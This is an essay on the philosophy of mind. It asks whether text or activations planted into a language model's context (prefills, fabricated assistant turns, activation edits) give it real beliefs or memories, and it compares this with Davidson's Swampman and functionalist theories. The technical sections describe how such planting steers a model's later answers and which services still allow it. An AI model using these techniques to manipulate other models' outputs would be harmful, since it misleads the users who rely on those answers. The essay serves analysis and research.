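# Swampman and planted transcripts: does a language model's implanted context have content, and is it belief or memory?

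## How words and internal states are planted in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Companies build chatbots by giving such a model the conversation so far and having it produce the assistant's next reply. The model usually produced the assistant's earlier lines too, but a developer can write a line, attribute it to the assistant and have the model continue from there. Someone who runs the model on their own machines can also change the numbers it computes without changing the words.

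Suppose a model continues from the line "I checked the file; the total is 412", but nobody checked a file. The model will still answer later questions as though the total were 412. This raises the questions of whether anything inside the model is then about a file, and whether the model believes or remembers anything. Philosophers have debated a similar question since the 1980s using Donald Davidson's Swampman, an imagined exact copy of a man that lacks the man's past. How similar the two cases are depends on some facts about how language models work.

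### One string, one token at a time

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A chat window shows separate turns, but the model receives a single unbroken sequence (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). The sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the results of any software tools and the assistant's own past replies. Labels mark who is supposed to be speaking. In the format that the developer Mistral documents for its models, a pair of markers encloses each user message, and another marker ends the assistant's reply that follows. The company running the service normally inserts the labels. The whole sequence, including the labels, is the transcript.

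A language model writes a reply one token at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling routine picks one, and the program adds that token to the end of the transcript and repeats. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same throughout, so everything specific to the conversation has to come from the transcript.

At each step, the program reuses results it computed for earlier tokens. As it processes a token, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on this one, and the value is the information they take from it. The program stores both in the key-value cache. These stored activations (activations are the numbers a model computes as it runs) are the context state. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang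 and Chen, 2026) puts the cache at roughly 320 kilobytes per token for a typical model with 70 billion weights, so a sentence of a dozen tokens takes up almost four megabytes.

### The same tokens give the same state

Let W stand for the weights and t₁, …, tₙ for the tokens of the transcript. The context state S after n tokens is

S = F_W(t₁, …, tₙ)

where F_W is the computation that the weights define. The formula has a place for the weights and a place for the tokens, and none for where the tokens came from. The same tokens give the same state whether the model sampled them or a person typed them.

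This follows from how the cache grows. When a whole text arrives at once, the program starts with an empty cache and processes all the tokens together. When the model is writing, the program uses the existing cache to process the newest token, then appends one entry. (Engineers call the first procedure the "prefill phase", but below, a prefill is text that another party places at the start of the model's reply.) *PrefillShare* (2026), a paper on sharing caches between models, represents both procedures as one function that takes either a full prompt and an empty cache or a single token and the cache so far.

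They give the same result because of causal masking, the rule that a token can use only itself and the tokens before it. The entry for t₁ depends only on W and t₁. The entry for t₂ depends on W, t₂ and the entry for t₁, so it depends only on W, t₁ and t₂. The same reasoning applies to each later token up to tₙ.

Choosing a word leaves no trace in the cache that reading the same word would not. When the model processes a typed sentence, it computes the same next-token probabilities at each position as it would have computed while writing, but the program ignores them because the next token is already there. When the model writes, the sampling routine uses those probabilities to draw a token, and only the token goes back in. The model may well have given a typed token a low probability, and its state can reflect that mismatch. But the state would have been the same if the sampling routine had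 drawn that token. Any ability of models to recognise planted text therefore has to rest on cues in the tokens themselves, such as how improbable they were.

Engineers already rely on the formula to save money. Li and colleagues describe serving systems in which two requests that begin with identical tokens point to the same physical blocks of memory, so the second request skips the computation for those tokens. One such system, SGLang, finds the longest stored sequence of tokens that matches the beginning of a new request and computes only the rest. Some services keep different users' caches apart, and DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* offers this as a privacy measure, but identical tokens would produce the same cached numbers either way.

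### Where the formula needs care

A planted transcript and a genuine one are the same input only if their tokens match, and identical wording on a screen does not guarantee this, because the same characters can sometimes be divided into tokens in more than one way. Role labels are the clearest case. Ye and colleagues note that if a user types something that looks like a label, the service may break it into ordinary characters. The model then receives different tokens from those of a real label.

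A second complication is that computers round when they add, so the order of additions affects the last digits. Horace He measured the effect in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Qwen model 1,000 times, with sampling set to always take the most probable token. In theory, every answer should have been the same, but the model produced 80 different ones. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 "New York City". The main cause was variation in server load, which changes how many requests a machine handles together and therefore the order of its additions. When that order was fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

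So on ordinary services the equation holds only up to rounding. These rounding differences are little help in telling from the state who wrote the text, because server load can produce them between two runs of the same genuine conversation as easily as between a genuine conversation and a typed copy. Reading a text in one pass can also round differently from writing it token by token. That difference seems a more promising sign of authorship, but it doesn't work on systems that keep no cache between requests, because they reread the earlier conversation at every turn, including the model's own words.

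Hidden reasoning matters more in practice. Many current models write out their reasoning before the visible reply. Anthropic returns this reasoning to developers in encrypted blocks, which they send back with the next message. The blocks sometimes go missing. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a conversation that moves from that model to most others continues without the earlier reasoning. The formula still holds, but for a shorter transcript, because the model that answers the follow-up question lacks tokens that helped to produce the first reply. But according to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a conversation that moves onto Claude Fable 5.2 keeps the reasoning that Claude Opus 5.5 produced, so a model may continue from reasoning that a different model wrote, with no experimenter involved.

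If a researcher edits the activations directly, by adding something to the numbers in the cache or to the numbers from which the program computes them, S no longer equals F_W(t₁, …, tₙ), so the transcript no longer determines the state.

### Four interventions

The lightest intervention is the prefill, in which an experimenter writes the first words of the reply, such as "I checked the file; the total is", and the model continues from there. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used prefills of about 25 words that broke off mid-sentence. Where possible, they also prefilled the reasoning before the answer, so that the model had to continue reasoning it had not written.

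An experimenter can instead rewrite an earlier turn. The developer's software usually sends the whole conversation with each request, so a rewritten turn is just different text in the next request. The model no longer receives the original wording and isn't told of the change.

The experimenter can also invent the history. Wang and colleagues did this with trivial preferences. They found questions that a model answered consistently, such as whether it would choose indie or blockbuster games. They then made up an assistant turn that committed the model to the opposite choice, added a user message asking for one final answer, and let the model respond. A person can use the same method to write a conversation of any length, including results from tools that never ran.

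These three methods change tokens, and whatever they put in the assistant's part of the transcript is planted text. Ye and colleagues write, "If you edit the string, you edit the model's reality", and add that rewritten responses become the model's new memories. This describes the model's behaviour well, but how the methods work doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether "memories" is the right word.

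Wang and colleagues call editing activations a different medium. A researcher pauses the computation at some layer, adds a list of numbers chosen to push the model toward a particular concept or answer, and lets the computation resume. Later tokens draw on the altered entries. The method requires access to the running model, so in practice either the developer or a researcher who has downloaded the weights does it.

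### Which services still accept a prefill

In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling as a way to skip preambles or keep a role-playing character consistent. Its recent models don't accept prefills. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that any prefill returns an error, as on Claude Fable 5, and the release notes for October 2026 warn that Claude Haiku 5.5 can return the same error. A changelog from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), dates the change to the 4.6 generation.

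Other companies still allow prefills. DeepSeek accepts prefilled answers and prefilled reasoning as test features. Huawei Cloud documented the settings for prefills in August 2026. Mistral's undated guide *Prefix Use Cases* and Alibaba Cloud's 2025 page *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* describe the same feature, but may not reflect what those services accept today. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that allowed the kinds of tampering they studied through OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies.

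Callers can still invent a history when prefills are refused because, according to Anthropic's developer reference, they supply the earlier turns, including the assistant's. Anthropic has restricted the editing of conversations that contain hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service checks that everything before a block of reasoning is unchanged since the model produced the block. If something has changed, the request fails unless the developer chooses to have the reasoning removed and proceed without it. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four other models. Anthropic says the check is meant to stop competitors from extracting the reasoning to train their own models. It runs on the server, outside the model, so it can block an altered transcript but adds nothing to the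 context state that would mark the remaining text as genuine.

### The file-total case

One example can illustrate the philosophical questions. A user asks an assistant for the total in a file, and the assistant's turn in the transcript then contains the sentence "I checked the file; the total is 412". To open a file, a model writes a request, which other software carries out before adding the file's contents to the transcript as a tool result. The example has four versions.

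| Version | Tool result in the transcript | Assistant's sentence | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 412 | "…the total is 412" | The model requested the file, received its contents and wrote the sentence |
| B | 412 | "…the total is 412" | An experimenter typed the whole transcript; no file exists |
| C | 412 | "…the total is 421" | As A, but someone then changed the assistant's figure |
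| D | 412 | "…the total is 412" | As A, but a researcher edited the activations so that the model acts as if the total were 421 |

In this comparison, every version runs on the same weights, and A and B match token for token, including any reasoning. B also runs on a machine that has never processed A. Otherwise, B might reuse memory blocks from a shared cache that were filled during A's run, and B's state would then have a real file in its past.

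By the formula, A and B have the same context state, apart from rounding. If the user asks "What was the total?", the model is equally likely to say 412 in both. They differ only in their history, because a file shaped the tokens in A and an experimenter's typing shaped them in B. C has the same state as A for every token before the altered figure, so the entries for the tool result are unchanged and the state carries both 412 and 421. D's transcript is identical to A's, so a person who read it would find nothing wrong, but the model answers the user's question with 421.

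Four questions arise about each version, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether the state has content, meaning that it is about something and could be true or false. The English sentence has a meaning for anyone who reads it, but the activations may not be about anything. The second is what the content is, if there is any. The answer is unclear in B because there is no file for "the file" to refer to, in C because there are two conflicting figures, and in D because the words and the behaviour do not match.

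Whether the state is a belief, whether it is a memory and whether it is knowledge are separate questions. A system might carry the information that the total is 412 without accepting it, much as a person can understand a sentence in a novel without taking it to be true. People often believe a figure because a colleague mentioned it, with no memory of having looked it up. They can also be right by luck, which most philosophers do not count as knowing. If an experimenter in version B had typed 412 at random, and a file with that total later turned up, the model's answer would match the file only by coincidence.

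## Davidson's Swampman and what a causal history is supposed to supply

Versions A and B of the file-total case give the model the same context state and differ only in how the text was produced. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of mind and language, used Swampman to argue that two physically identical beings can differ in what they think because their pasts differ. He published the story in his 1987 essay "Knowing One's Own Mind", reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001).

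Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by pure coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him, made of different molecules. The copy walks out of the swamp and seems to recognise Davidson's friends and to return their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

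Davidson still thinks there is a difference. The copy can't recognise his friends, because it has never met anyone. It can't know their names or remember his house. When it makes the sound "house", it doesn't mean what he means, because it never learned the sound in a setting that would give it that meaning, "or any meaning at all". He doesn't see how the copy could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts.

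Some of these denials are easier to accept than others. Leclerc (2005), in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, explains them with an idea from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Some properties are "rooted" outside the present, meaning that a thing can have them now only if it also exists at some other time. For example, a divorced person must have existed earlier, when they were married. Remembering one's father and recognising a friend also require a past, so almost by definition a creature that began to exist a second ago can do neither. Leclerc also counts knowing the meaning of a word as a rooted property, but a critic can object that perhaps Swampman knows English without having learned it. The denial that he has any thoughts is even harder to accept.

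In a footnote, Davidson says that an object created by accident or by people could think, so Swampman's origin alone doesn't rule out thought. But he thinks Swampman needs time to build up a causal history with things before anyone can sensibly say that Swampman thinks or talks about them. He doesn't say in the footnote how much time.

The same footnote credits Stephen Stich, who had used a very similar example in 1978. Stich imagined a manufactured replica of himself and concluded that scientific psychology should ignore any differences between a person and such a copy. In 1976, Christopher Boorse had imagined animals coming into existence by accident, to object to the view that organs get their functions from their evolutionary past. In 1984, Ruth Millikan imagined a person's double forming by cosmic accident and argued that it would have no beliefs because it would lack the right evolutionary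 history. Millikan and Davidson reach similar verdicts for different reasons. The difference matters for language models because they have some kinds of history and lack others.

### Why Davidson thinks words need a past

Davidson's view is a form of externalism, the claim that what people think and mean depends partly on things outside their bodies. In the best-known argument for externalism, Hilary Putnam imagined two people who are physically alike. One learned the word "water" around water, and the other, on a distant planet, learned it around a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. Putnam concluded that their words refer to different liquids. Davidson agrees, and thinks the point applies to language in general.

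Davidson's argument starts from how anyone learns what another person means. Suppose a speaker says "raton" whenever a mouse appears in good light, and nothing else prompts the word. An interpreter will take "raton" to mean mouse, because mice cause the speaker to say it. If the causes of people's words had no bearing on what the words mean, nobody could work out what anyone else was saying. So Davidson argues that, in the simplest cases, a word means whatever has regularly caused the speaker to apply it.

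This leaves a problem, because every use of a word has many causes. When someone says "cow", a cow is one cause, but so is the pattern of light on the speaker's retina. Davidson's solution requires a second person. A teacher and a learner both react to the cow and to each other's reactions, and the cow is the cause they share. He calls this triangulation, and he thinks that without it nothing would settle which cause a thought is about.

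A person can learn some words without encountering the things they refer to, as when someone learns "guanaco" from books, provided that some of their other words come from direct exposure to things. When Swampman first appears, he has had no such exposure for any of his words.

None of this reasoning depends on Swampman. Davidson says his case for externalism requires no science fiction, and in a later essay he admits that he generally distrusts thought experiments about conditions that never arise. He uses the story mainly to show that a thought can depend on history and still be a state of the head. He compares thoughts to sunburn, which is a condition of the skin that only the sun can cause. If the sun burned one person and a lamp burned another, their skin could be in exactly the same condition, but only the first person would have a sunburn.

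The comparison also applies to versions A and B, although Davidson never discussed such a case. The two caches could contain the same numbers even though only the one in A recorded what a file contained. An engineer could not tell them apart by inspecting them, just as a doctor could not tell from the skin alone where a patient had been.

Leclerc fairly objects that skin isn't about anything, whereas a thought is. The sunburn example shows that identical states can deserve different descriptions because of their histories, but not that "about a file" is one of those descriptions. Davidson needs his argument about interpretation to show that.

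### Learning, selection and contact

Philosophers who say that Swampman lacks a history can mean three things. The first is a learning history, the encounters through which an individual acquired its words and concepts. Davidson means this when he says that Swampman never learned "house". The second is a selection history, the process that preserved a mechanism because of what it did. Frogs, for example, have a mechanism for snapping at insects because it helped their ancestors catch food. Millikan's verdict rests on this kind of history. The third is causal contact with a particular thing, such as the meetings that allow Davidson to recognise a friend.

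A creature can have one kind of causal history without another. When a young frog snaps at its first fly, natural selection explains the signal that triggers the snap, but the frog has learned nothing about flies. A fluent English speaker has learned the word "wife" but has had no contact with most people's wives. The line between learning and selection is less sharp. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, notes that selection arguably also happens among neural connections within one lifetime, in which case some learning is a form of selection.

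Papineau also gives a reason to treat causal contact separately. He imagines his own double standing in a swamp. It would seem odd to deny that the double can represent the water as wet or the dry bank as a good place to sit, since its internal states guide its behaviour suitably. There is more doubt about whether it can represent Papineau's wife, Rose, because it has never had causal contact with her. Papineau says this while setting out the case against his own theory, which ties representation to selection history. He ultimately thinks the double is a fake representer, much as a liquid with the wrong chemistry would be fake water.

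Even so, the example separates general content, which could apply to any number of things, from particular content, which concerns one individual. If a woman exactly like Rose lived on another planet, nothing inside the double would make its state about one woman rather than the other. A history of contact with one of them could settle which woman the state is about. A state about wetness doesn't raise this problem, because the double doesn't have to single out one wet thing from others like it. Davidson would deny the double both kinds of content, but someone who finds that too severe can still accept that particular content needs contact.

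### Applying the distinctions to the file

Swampman has none of these histories. A model that reads a planted transcript has trained weights, and in version B it also has a text that a person wrote.

| | Learning history | Selection history | Contact with the particular thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swampman on his first day | None | None | None with Davidson's friends or house |
| Model in version A | Training, largely on human text | Training favoured weights that predicted text well | A tool result from the file |
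| Model in version B | Same as A | Same as A | None, because no file exists |

Whether training is the right kind of learning or selection is open to dispute. Davidson and Papineau do not discuss planted transcripts in these works, so the verdicts below come from applying their distinctions.

In version B, "the file" picks out nothing. "Total" is a general word and may still mean a sum, even if nobody has added up any figures. But "the total" in this sentence means the total in the file, so it also picks out nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence containing a description that fits nothing is false or neither true nor false, but on both views the sentence in B is not true.

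If the user in version B had uploaded a real file and the experimenter had made up only the assistant's line, "the file" could pick out the user's file through the user's own words, and the planted claim would be right or wrong about that file. If instead a file with a total of 412 happened to exist on a computer unconnected to the conversation, it would be in Rose's position, matching what the sentence describes without any causal link to it.

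In versions C and D, the tool result does come from a real file. The altered sentence in C gives the total as 421, so it is a mistake about that file. D is harder to classify because no word in the transcript expresses the edited figure, 421.

Davidson's own standard may be too strict for any of the versions to meet. A model trained only on text has learned every word from other words, as a reader learns "guanaco", and Davidson insists that such learning must eventually rest on direct exposure to things. If the exposure has to be the model's own, the state in A is no more a thought than the state in B. Training on images, or with tools that act on real files, would bring a model closer to meeting his standard. His footnote also leaves room for artificial thinkers.

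A model might also gain some causal history during a conversation. If the model in B went on to open a real file, its later sentences would be causally connected to that file, but the planted sentence still would not be. Because the weights stay fixed, the model would keep this new history only as long as the transcript lasted.

### What the planted words mean in English

Whatever the model might have in mind, the planted sentence is in English, and English words have public meanings that don't depend on any one reader. Philosophers disagree about whether words keep those meanings when a model produces them.

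*Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, by Koch, argues that names in a language model's output do refer. Koch relies on Saul Kripke's account, in which someone gives a thing a name and the name keeps referring to that thing as speakers pick it up from one another. In Koch's example, Martha has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Although the only thing she has heard about him is false, if she then asks who Obama is, her question is about the former president.

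Kripke added the condition that people who pick up a name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Koch assumes that models have no intentions, so this condition seems to exclude them. He answers that the intention matters only because it keeps later uses in line with earlier ones, and that training does the same by making a model continue to use words as people used them in the training text. He extends the argument from names to words for kinds of things, such as "gold" and "money".

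Green reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*. Green doubts that models use words in just the same way as people, who also use them to apologise, or to describe a beach ball in front of them. Koch's argument also explains little about words such as "all" and "not", whose meanings don't consist in referring to things. This gap affects the file-total sentence, which contains "the" and "is".

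Green turns instead to what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language and in keeping with its grammar. A person can do this without understanding the words. Someone who knows only that the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" consists of a noun and a verb can still say it, and it will still mean that the dog barks. If dust happened to settle in the shape of that sentence, there would be no words on the floor, because grammar played no part in forming the pattern. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings. This argument requires only that a model be sensitive to grammar, and it doesn't show that the model understands anything.

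Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, take the opposite view. If a woman says that a bat is stuck in the window, whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on which she had in mind. They argue that all language works like this, because the same sounds could belong to countless possible languages, and a speaker's intentions determine which one is in use. These intentions needn't be conscious, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models lack even unconscious ones, and that readers supply the meaning themselves, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like a sentence.

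Part of their case against models is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever meaning is relevant. This is true of the numbers processing starts with, but in later layers the activations for a word also depend on the words before it, so they can differ between the animal and the sports equipment. This doesn't affect their broader claim that numbers alone don't determine an interpretation.

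Their view surprisingly implies, though they don't say so, that the sentence the experimenter typed in version B has a meaning while the identical sentence the model wrote in version A has none. They accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because the machine preserves what a person wrote, and a transcript preserves typed words at least as well. They hint at an exception for output that relies on a user's prompt, which might give the sentence in A a meaning too, since the user asked for the total. A prefill leads to a stranger result. If a person typed "I checked the file; the total is" and the model added "412", the words would have a meaning but the number wouldn't.

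Koch and Green have no reason to deny that the typed sentence in B is meaningful either, since the person who typed it speaks English. The experimenter needn't be asserting it. As Green notes, actors say their lines without committing themselves to the content, and a person who writes a fictional assistant turn does much the same. But the public meaning of "the file" can't make up for the missing file, because the context has to determine which file the phrase refers to.

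### Public meaning and the model's own state

The public meaning of a transcript's words doesn't determine whether the model's activations are about anything. The words would keep that meaning if someone printed the transcript and deleted the model.

The words could also lose their public meaning while the context state stayed the same. Suppose a random letter generator happened to produce all of version B's transcript. Koch holds that a random generator's output is not a sentence of English even if it looks like one, and Green says the same about dust that looks like a sentence. The tokens would still match those in A and B, so the context state would match too. So anyone who thinks the state gets its content from the public meaning of the words has to say that identical states can differ in content, as Davidson says of himself and Swampman.

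In version D, the researcher plants numbers rather than words, and those numbers have no meaning in English. If the edited state represents the total as 421, that content must come from something else, such as what the state now does inside the model or what training shaped the model to do.

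## Current-role functionalism: why a planted state can be a real belief

If the edited numbers in version D are about a total of 421, that may be because of what they now do. Functionalists hold that a state counts as a pain, a belief or a desire because of the job it does, whatever it is made of. Current-role functionalism adds that the job it does now is enough, however the state arose. On this view, Swampman has a mind from his first moment because his internal states do everything that Davidson's did. The same reasoning seems to imply that the model in version B has whatever beliefs the model in version A has.

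### States defined by their jobs

In *What is functionalism*, Block illustrates the idea with a simple machine that reports whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. It has two states, P and Q. In P, a 1 makes the machine print "Odd" and move to Q. In Q, a 1 makes it print "Even" and move back to P. These rules fully define P, so P could be the position of a gear or a voltage in a circuit, as long as it does this job.

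The rules contain nothing about the machine's past. If lightning assembled the machine already in Q, it would be in Q just as fully as a machine that had received a 1. It would also make a mistake, because it would print "Even" when it received its first 1. Block doesn't discuss this case, but a current-role functionalist would say something similar about Swampman. He has real beliefs, though many of those about his own life are false because he has the states without the history that usually produces them.

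Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, proposed that pain is a state of this kind in a much larger machine. The machine has a table giving, for each combination of a state and sensory inputs, the probability of each next state and each output. Putnam preferred this to identifying pain with a physical state of the brain, because mammals, reptiles and octopuses would then all have to share one physical state whenever they were in pain, and he thought it likelier that they share an organisation. Since everything fits some such table under some description, he also required that a creature that feels pain have something like an ordering of preferences and an ability to learn from experience.

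A language model fits Putnam's machine model unusually well. The weights act as the machine table, the context state as the machine's state and new tokens as the inputs, and the output is a probability for each possible next token. Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that the simplest version of Putnam's theory equates mental states with total states of the machine. But the context state carries everything in the conversation, so it can't be a single belief about a file. A theory of belief therefore needs a way to pick out parts of the total state.

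In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, David Lewis (1972) imagines a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X was Body's partner in Uganda seventeen years ago, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. Nobody in the room has heard the names before, but the story gives them a meaning. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard turn out to be the only three people who fit it, they are X, Y and Z. Lewis writes the story as T[t], where t is the list of new names. Replacing the names with variables gives T[x], and t stands for the one list of things that makes T[x] true.

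Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind, made up of truisms everyone knows about how mental states, stimuli and behaviour cause one another. For example, someone who wants a drink and believes there is water in a glass tends to reach for it. "Belief" and "desire" name whatever states fit most of these truisms. The fit needn't be perfect, just as the detective's story would still be about Peacock if it put the visit to the attic twenty minutes too early.

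Lewis did not write about language models, but his approach suggests what to look for in the file-total case. A state that amounts to a belief that the total is 412 should lead the model to answer 412 when a user asks for the total, answer 824 when the user asks for double, and warn someone whose budget is 400. The state should also change if the model receives a corrected file with a different total.

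### Why the origin drops out

A and B pass or fail these tests together. Let O be the origin of the transcript, u the user's next message and r the model's reply. Then, apart from rounding,

P(r | S, u, O) = P(r | S, u)

Anyone who knows the context state (S) and the next message (u) learns nothing more about the reply by finding out who wrote the transcript (O). Statisticians say that S and u "screen off" O.

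The equation holds because the model generates one token at a time, and each step uses only the weights, S, u and the tokens of the reply so far. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities at these steps, so it does not depend on O.

The equation has to include u because the two models can receive different messages later. If the user asks the model to open the file again, version A returns the contents of a real file and version B returns an error. The models would then behave differently, but the difference would come from the new input.

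A functionalist can argue that people attribute beliefs to a system to explain and predict what it does. The state in B explains the model's replies just as well as the state in A does, and facts about the typist add nothing to the explanation. So if the state in A is a belief, the state in B is the same belief. Stich's argument about his replica has the same structure.

The argument is weakest where it moves from behaviour to belief. The equation predicts which tokens a model will produce, but not whether they are true. In A, the answer matches the file because the file shaped the transcript, and S alone can't explain that match. Someone who thinks belief depends partly on a connection to the world can accept the equation and still reject the conclusion. Davidson could point to sunburn again, since how burned skin peels depends only on its present condition, whatever burned it.

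Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, replies by separating the belief that governs behaviour, which is in the head, from ordinary belief reports, which also depend on what is outside it. His example is Pierre, who has heard of London under the French name "Londres" and believes that it is pretty. If the city he had heard of under that name had been Bristol, people would have reported that he believed Bristol was pretty, but Lewis thinks his psychology could have been just the same.

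On this distinction, A and B contain the same belief in the narrow sense, roughly that the assistant checked a file and its total was 412. A report that mentions the particular file, such as "the model believes that the March invoice comes to 412", could be correct only in A. The shared belief is true in A but not in B, where there is no file.

### The altered figure and the edited activations

In C, the tool result gives 412 and the altered sentence gives 421. For a current-role functionalist, what the model believes depends on what it would do next. If it answers 421, doubles that to 842 and never returns to the tool result, it believes the total is 421. If it notices the mismatch and corrects the figure, it believes the total is 412. But it might answer 421 when the user asks for the total and 412 when the user asks it to read out the file.

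Lewis allows for such cases. He thinks that when two interpretations of a person are equally good, there is no fact about which is right. We can credit the person with only what the interpretations share or, more daringly, with everything in both. On the cautious option, the model in C believes that the total is either 412 or 421, while on the daring one it believes that the total is 412 and also that it is 421.

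Whether someone tampered with the figure makes no difference to the functionalist. Suppose a model received 412 and miscopied it as 421 without anyone interfering. Its transcript would match the one in C token for token, so its context state would match too, and it would believe whatever the model in C believes.

In D, the model is stipulated to act as if the total were 421, but this doesn't by itself show that it has the belief, because a shallow edit could produce the same behaviour. The edit might only make the token "421" more probable whenever someone asks for a total. The model might then answer 421 and, one question later, deny that the total is more than 415. That would be more like a verbal tic than a belief. If the model instead doubles the figure to 842, warns a user whose budget is 415 and disagrees with a colleague who thinks the total is 412, the edited state functions as a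 belief, even if no word in the transcript means 421.

It also matters whether the researcher intervenes once or continually. If the researcher changes the cache only once, the later replies depend on the edited S, so the screening-off equation still holds. If the researcher keeps adding the same numbers at every step, S alone no longer determines the replies, because the interference also helps produce them. That makes it harder to say the belief is the model's own.

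### Does an unusual cause disqualify a state?

The tests so far mostly concern what a state causes, but everyday psychology also covers what causes a state. People usually come to believe things about a file by reading it, or by hearing from someone who has. A role can require a particular past. In the detective's story, only someone who had worked with Body in Uganda could be X. If a belief about a file had to come from a file, the state in B would not qualify.

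Lewis avoids this result by looking at a state's typical role. His example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, which has the number 6099241494 in register 17 when its hardware is in a certain state. In one calculator that was defective when it left the factory, that state has different causes and effects. Lewis argues that the defective calculator still has the number in register 17 when it is in that state, because that is what the state is in calculators of its type. He had argued in the same way that a madman could be in pain even if his pain had strange causes and effects.

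Hallucination is a more familiar example of an abnormal cause. A drug can give someone an experience of a cat on the bed when no cat is there. The experience is still perceptual, because cats are the normal cause of experiences like it. Similarly, models with these weights usually enter the state in B by receiving a file's contents and writing a sentence about them, but this time someone typed the text instead. A functionalist who follows Lewis can therefore say that the model has a real belief with an abnormal cause.

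The model has the same weights as many other running copies, so there is little doubt about which group sets the standard for what is typical of it. The standard is less clear for Swampman, who has no relatives. One could class him with human beings because his body works like theirs, but Lewis admits that there may be no definite answer about which kind a creature belongs to.

The cause in B may not even be abnormal. Putnam counted inputs at the sense organs, and the closest thing a text-only model has to a sense organ is the point where tokens come in. A and B receive the same tokens there. The cause in B looks unusual only if we trace it further back, to a file rather than a person at a keyboard.

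Relying on a population creates problems. Lewis holds that exceptions must be rare. If "typical" meant "most frequent", and researchers ran so many planted transcripts that genuine ones became unusual, the state in A could stop being a belief because of what happened on other people's machines. Lewis includes some merely possible members of a kind in the comparison, so the number of actual runs would not by itself determine what is typical. But he grants that it seems wrong for one person's mental states to depend on what causes what in somebody else, and he presents his view as a compromise.

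*Of Mice and Madmen* raises a more serious objection, that on Lewis's approach anyone could be interpreted as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires. Roughly, if an interpreter swaps the labels on two mental states of one person among billions, what is typical in the population hardly changes, so facts about what is typical can't determine which labels are right for that person. The paper doesn't conclude that functionalists should give up their view. An obvious repair is to give more weight to how a state behaves in the individual who has it, which would favour treating A and B alike.

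### Content without a past

A state's role might make it a belief without settling what it is about. The numbers in a cache affect other numbers, but we still need to explain why a certain pattern of them is about the total in a file. Davidson appealed to history to explain this, but a current-role functionalist needs another explanation.

Frank Ramsey suggested an alternative in 1927. His example was a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar because it believes they are poisonous. The belief has that content because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous and wastes food if they aren't. J. T. Whyte generalized this idea in "Success Semantics" (1990). On his account, a belief is true under the condition that guarantees the success of the actions it and a desire together produce.

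Neither philosopher discussed planted text, but their idea applies easily to it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the total in the file, and the assistant sends $412. Assume for now that it wants to pay exactly the right amount. The payment succeeds only if the total is 412, so that is what the assistant believes. In D the assistant sends $421, which would be right only if the total were 421, so the edited state has a content that does not come from the words of the transcript. In B the payment could succeed only if there were a file with a total of 412. That condition gives the belief its content, and the belief is false because there is no such file.

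The payment also fails if the account number is wrong, so a single action tests several beliefs together, and separating them requires looking at many different actions. A bigger problem is that the theory explains beliefs in terms of desires, whose content also needs explaining. With a thirsty animal, we can point to the water that ends its thirst and rewards its search. A language model has nothing so obvious. The closest thing may be the reward it received in training, but using that would make content depend on the model's history again.

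Other philosophers agree that content depends on biological function but don't define function by a trait's history. On the historical account, hearts are for pumping because pumping helped earlier animals survive. Marshall Abrams, in "Teleosemantics without Natural Selection" (2005), looks at how a trait now tends to affect an organism's chances. Bence Nanay, in "Teleosemantics without Etiology" (2014), looks at what a trait would contribute in situations similar to the actual one. On either approach, Swampman's heart is for pumping from the start. It can also malfunction, which matters because a theory of content has to allow for error.

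Applying this to a language model requires a substitute for survival. One candidate is staying in service, since customers tend to abandon a model that misreports their files. The context state in B might then have the function of carrying a figure from a tool result to later answers, because it would do so in similar conversations and users would benefit. A's state would have the same function. Papineau rejects history-free accounts of this kind.

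### How much of a belief's job does planted text do?

This supports treating A and B alike, but it leaves open whether either contains a belief. Lewis defines belief and desire together, so a system with belief-like states and nothing like desires would fit his definition poorly. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) accordingly divides the question into whether models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

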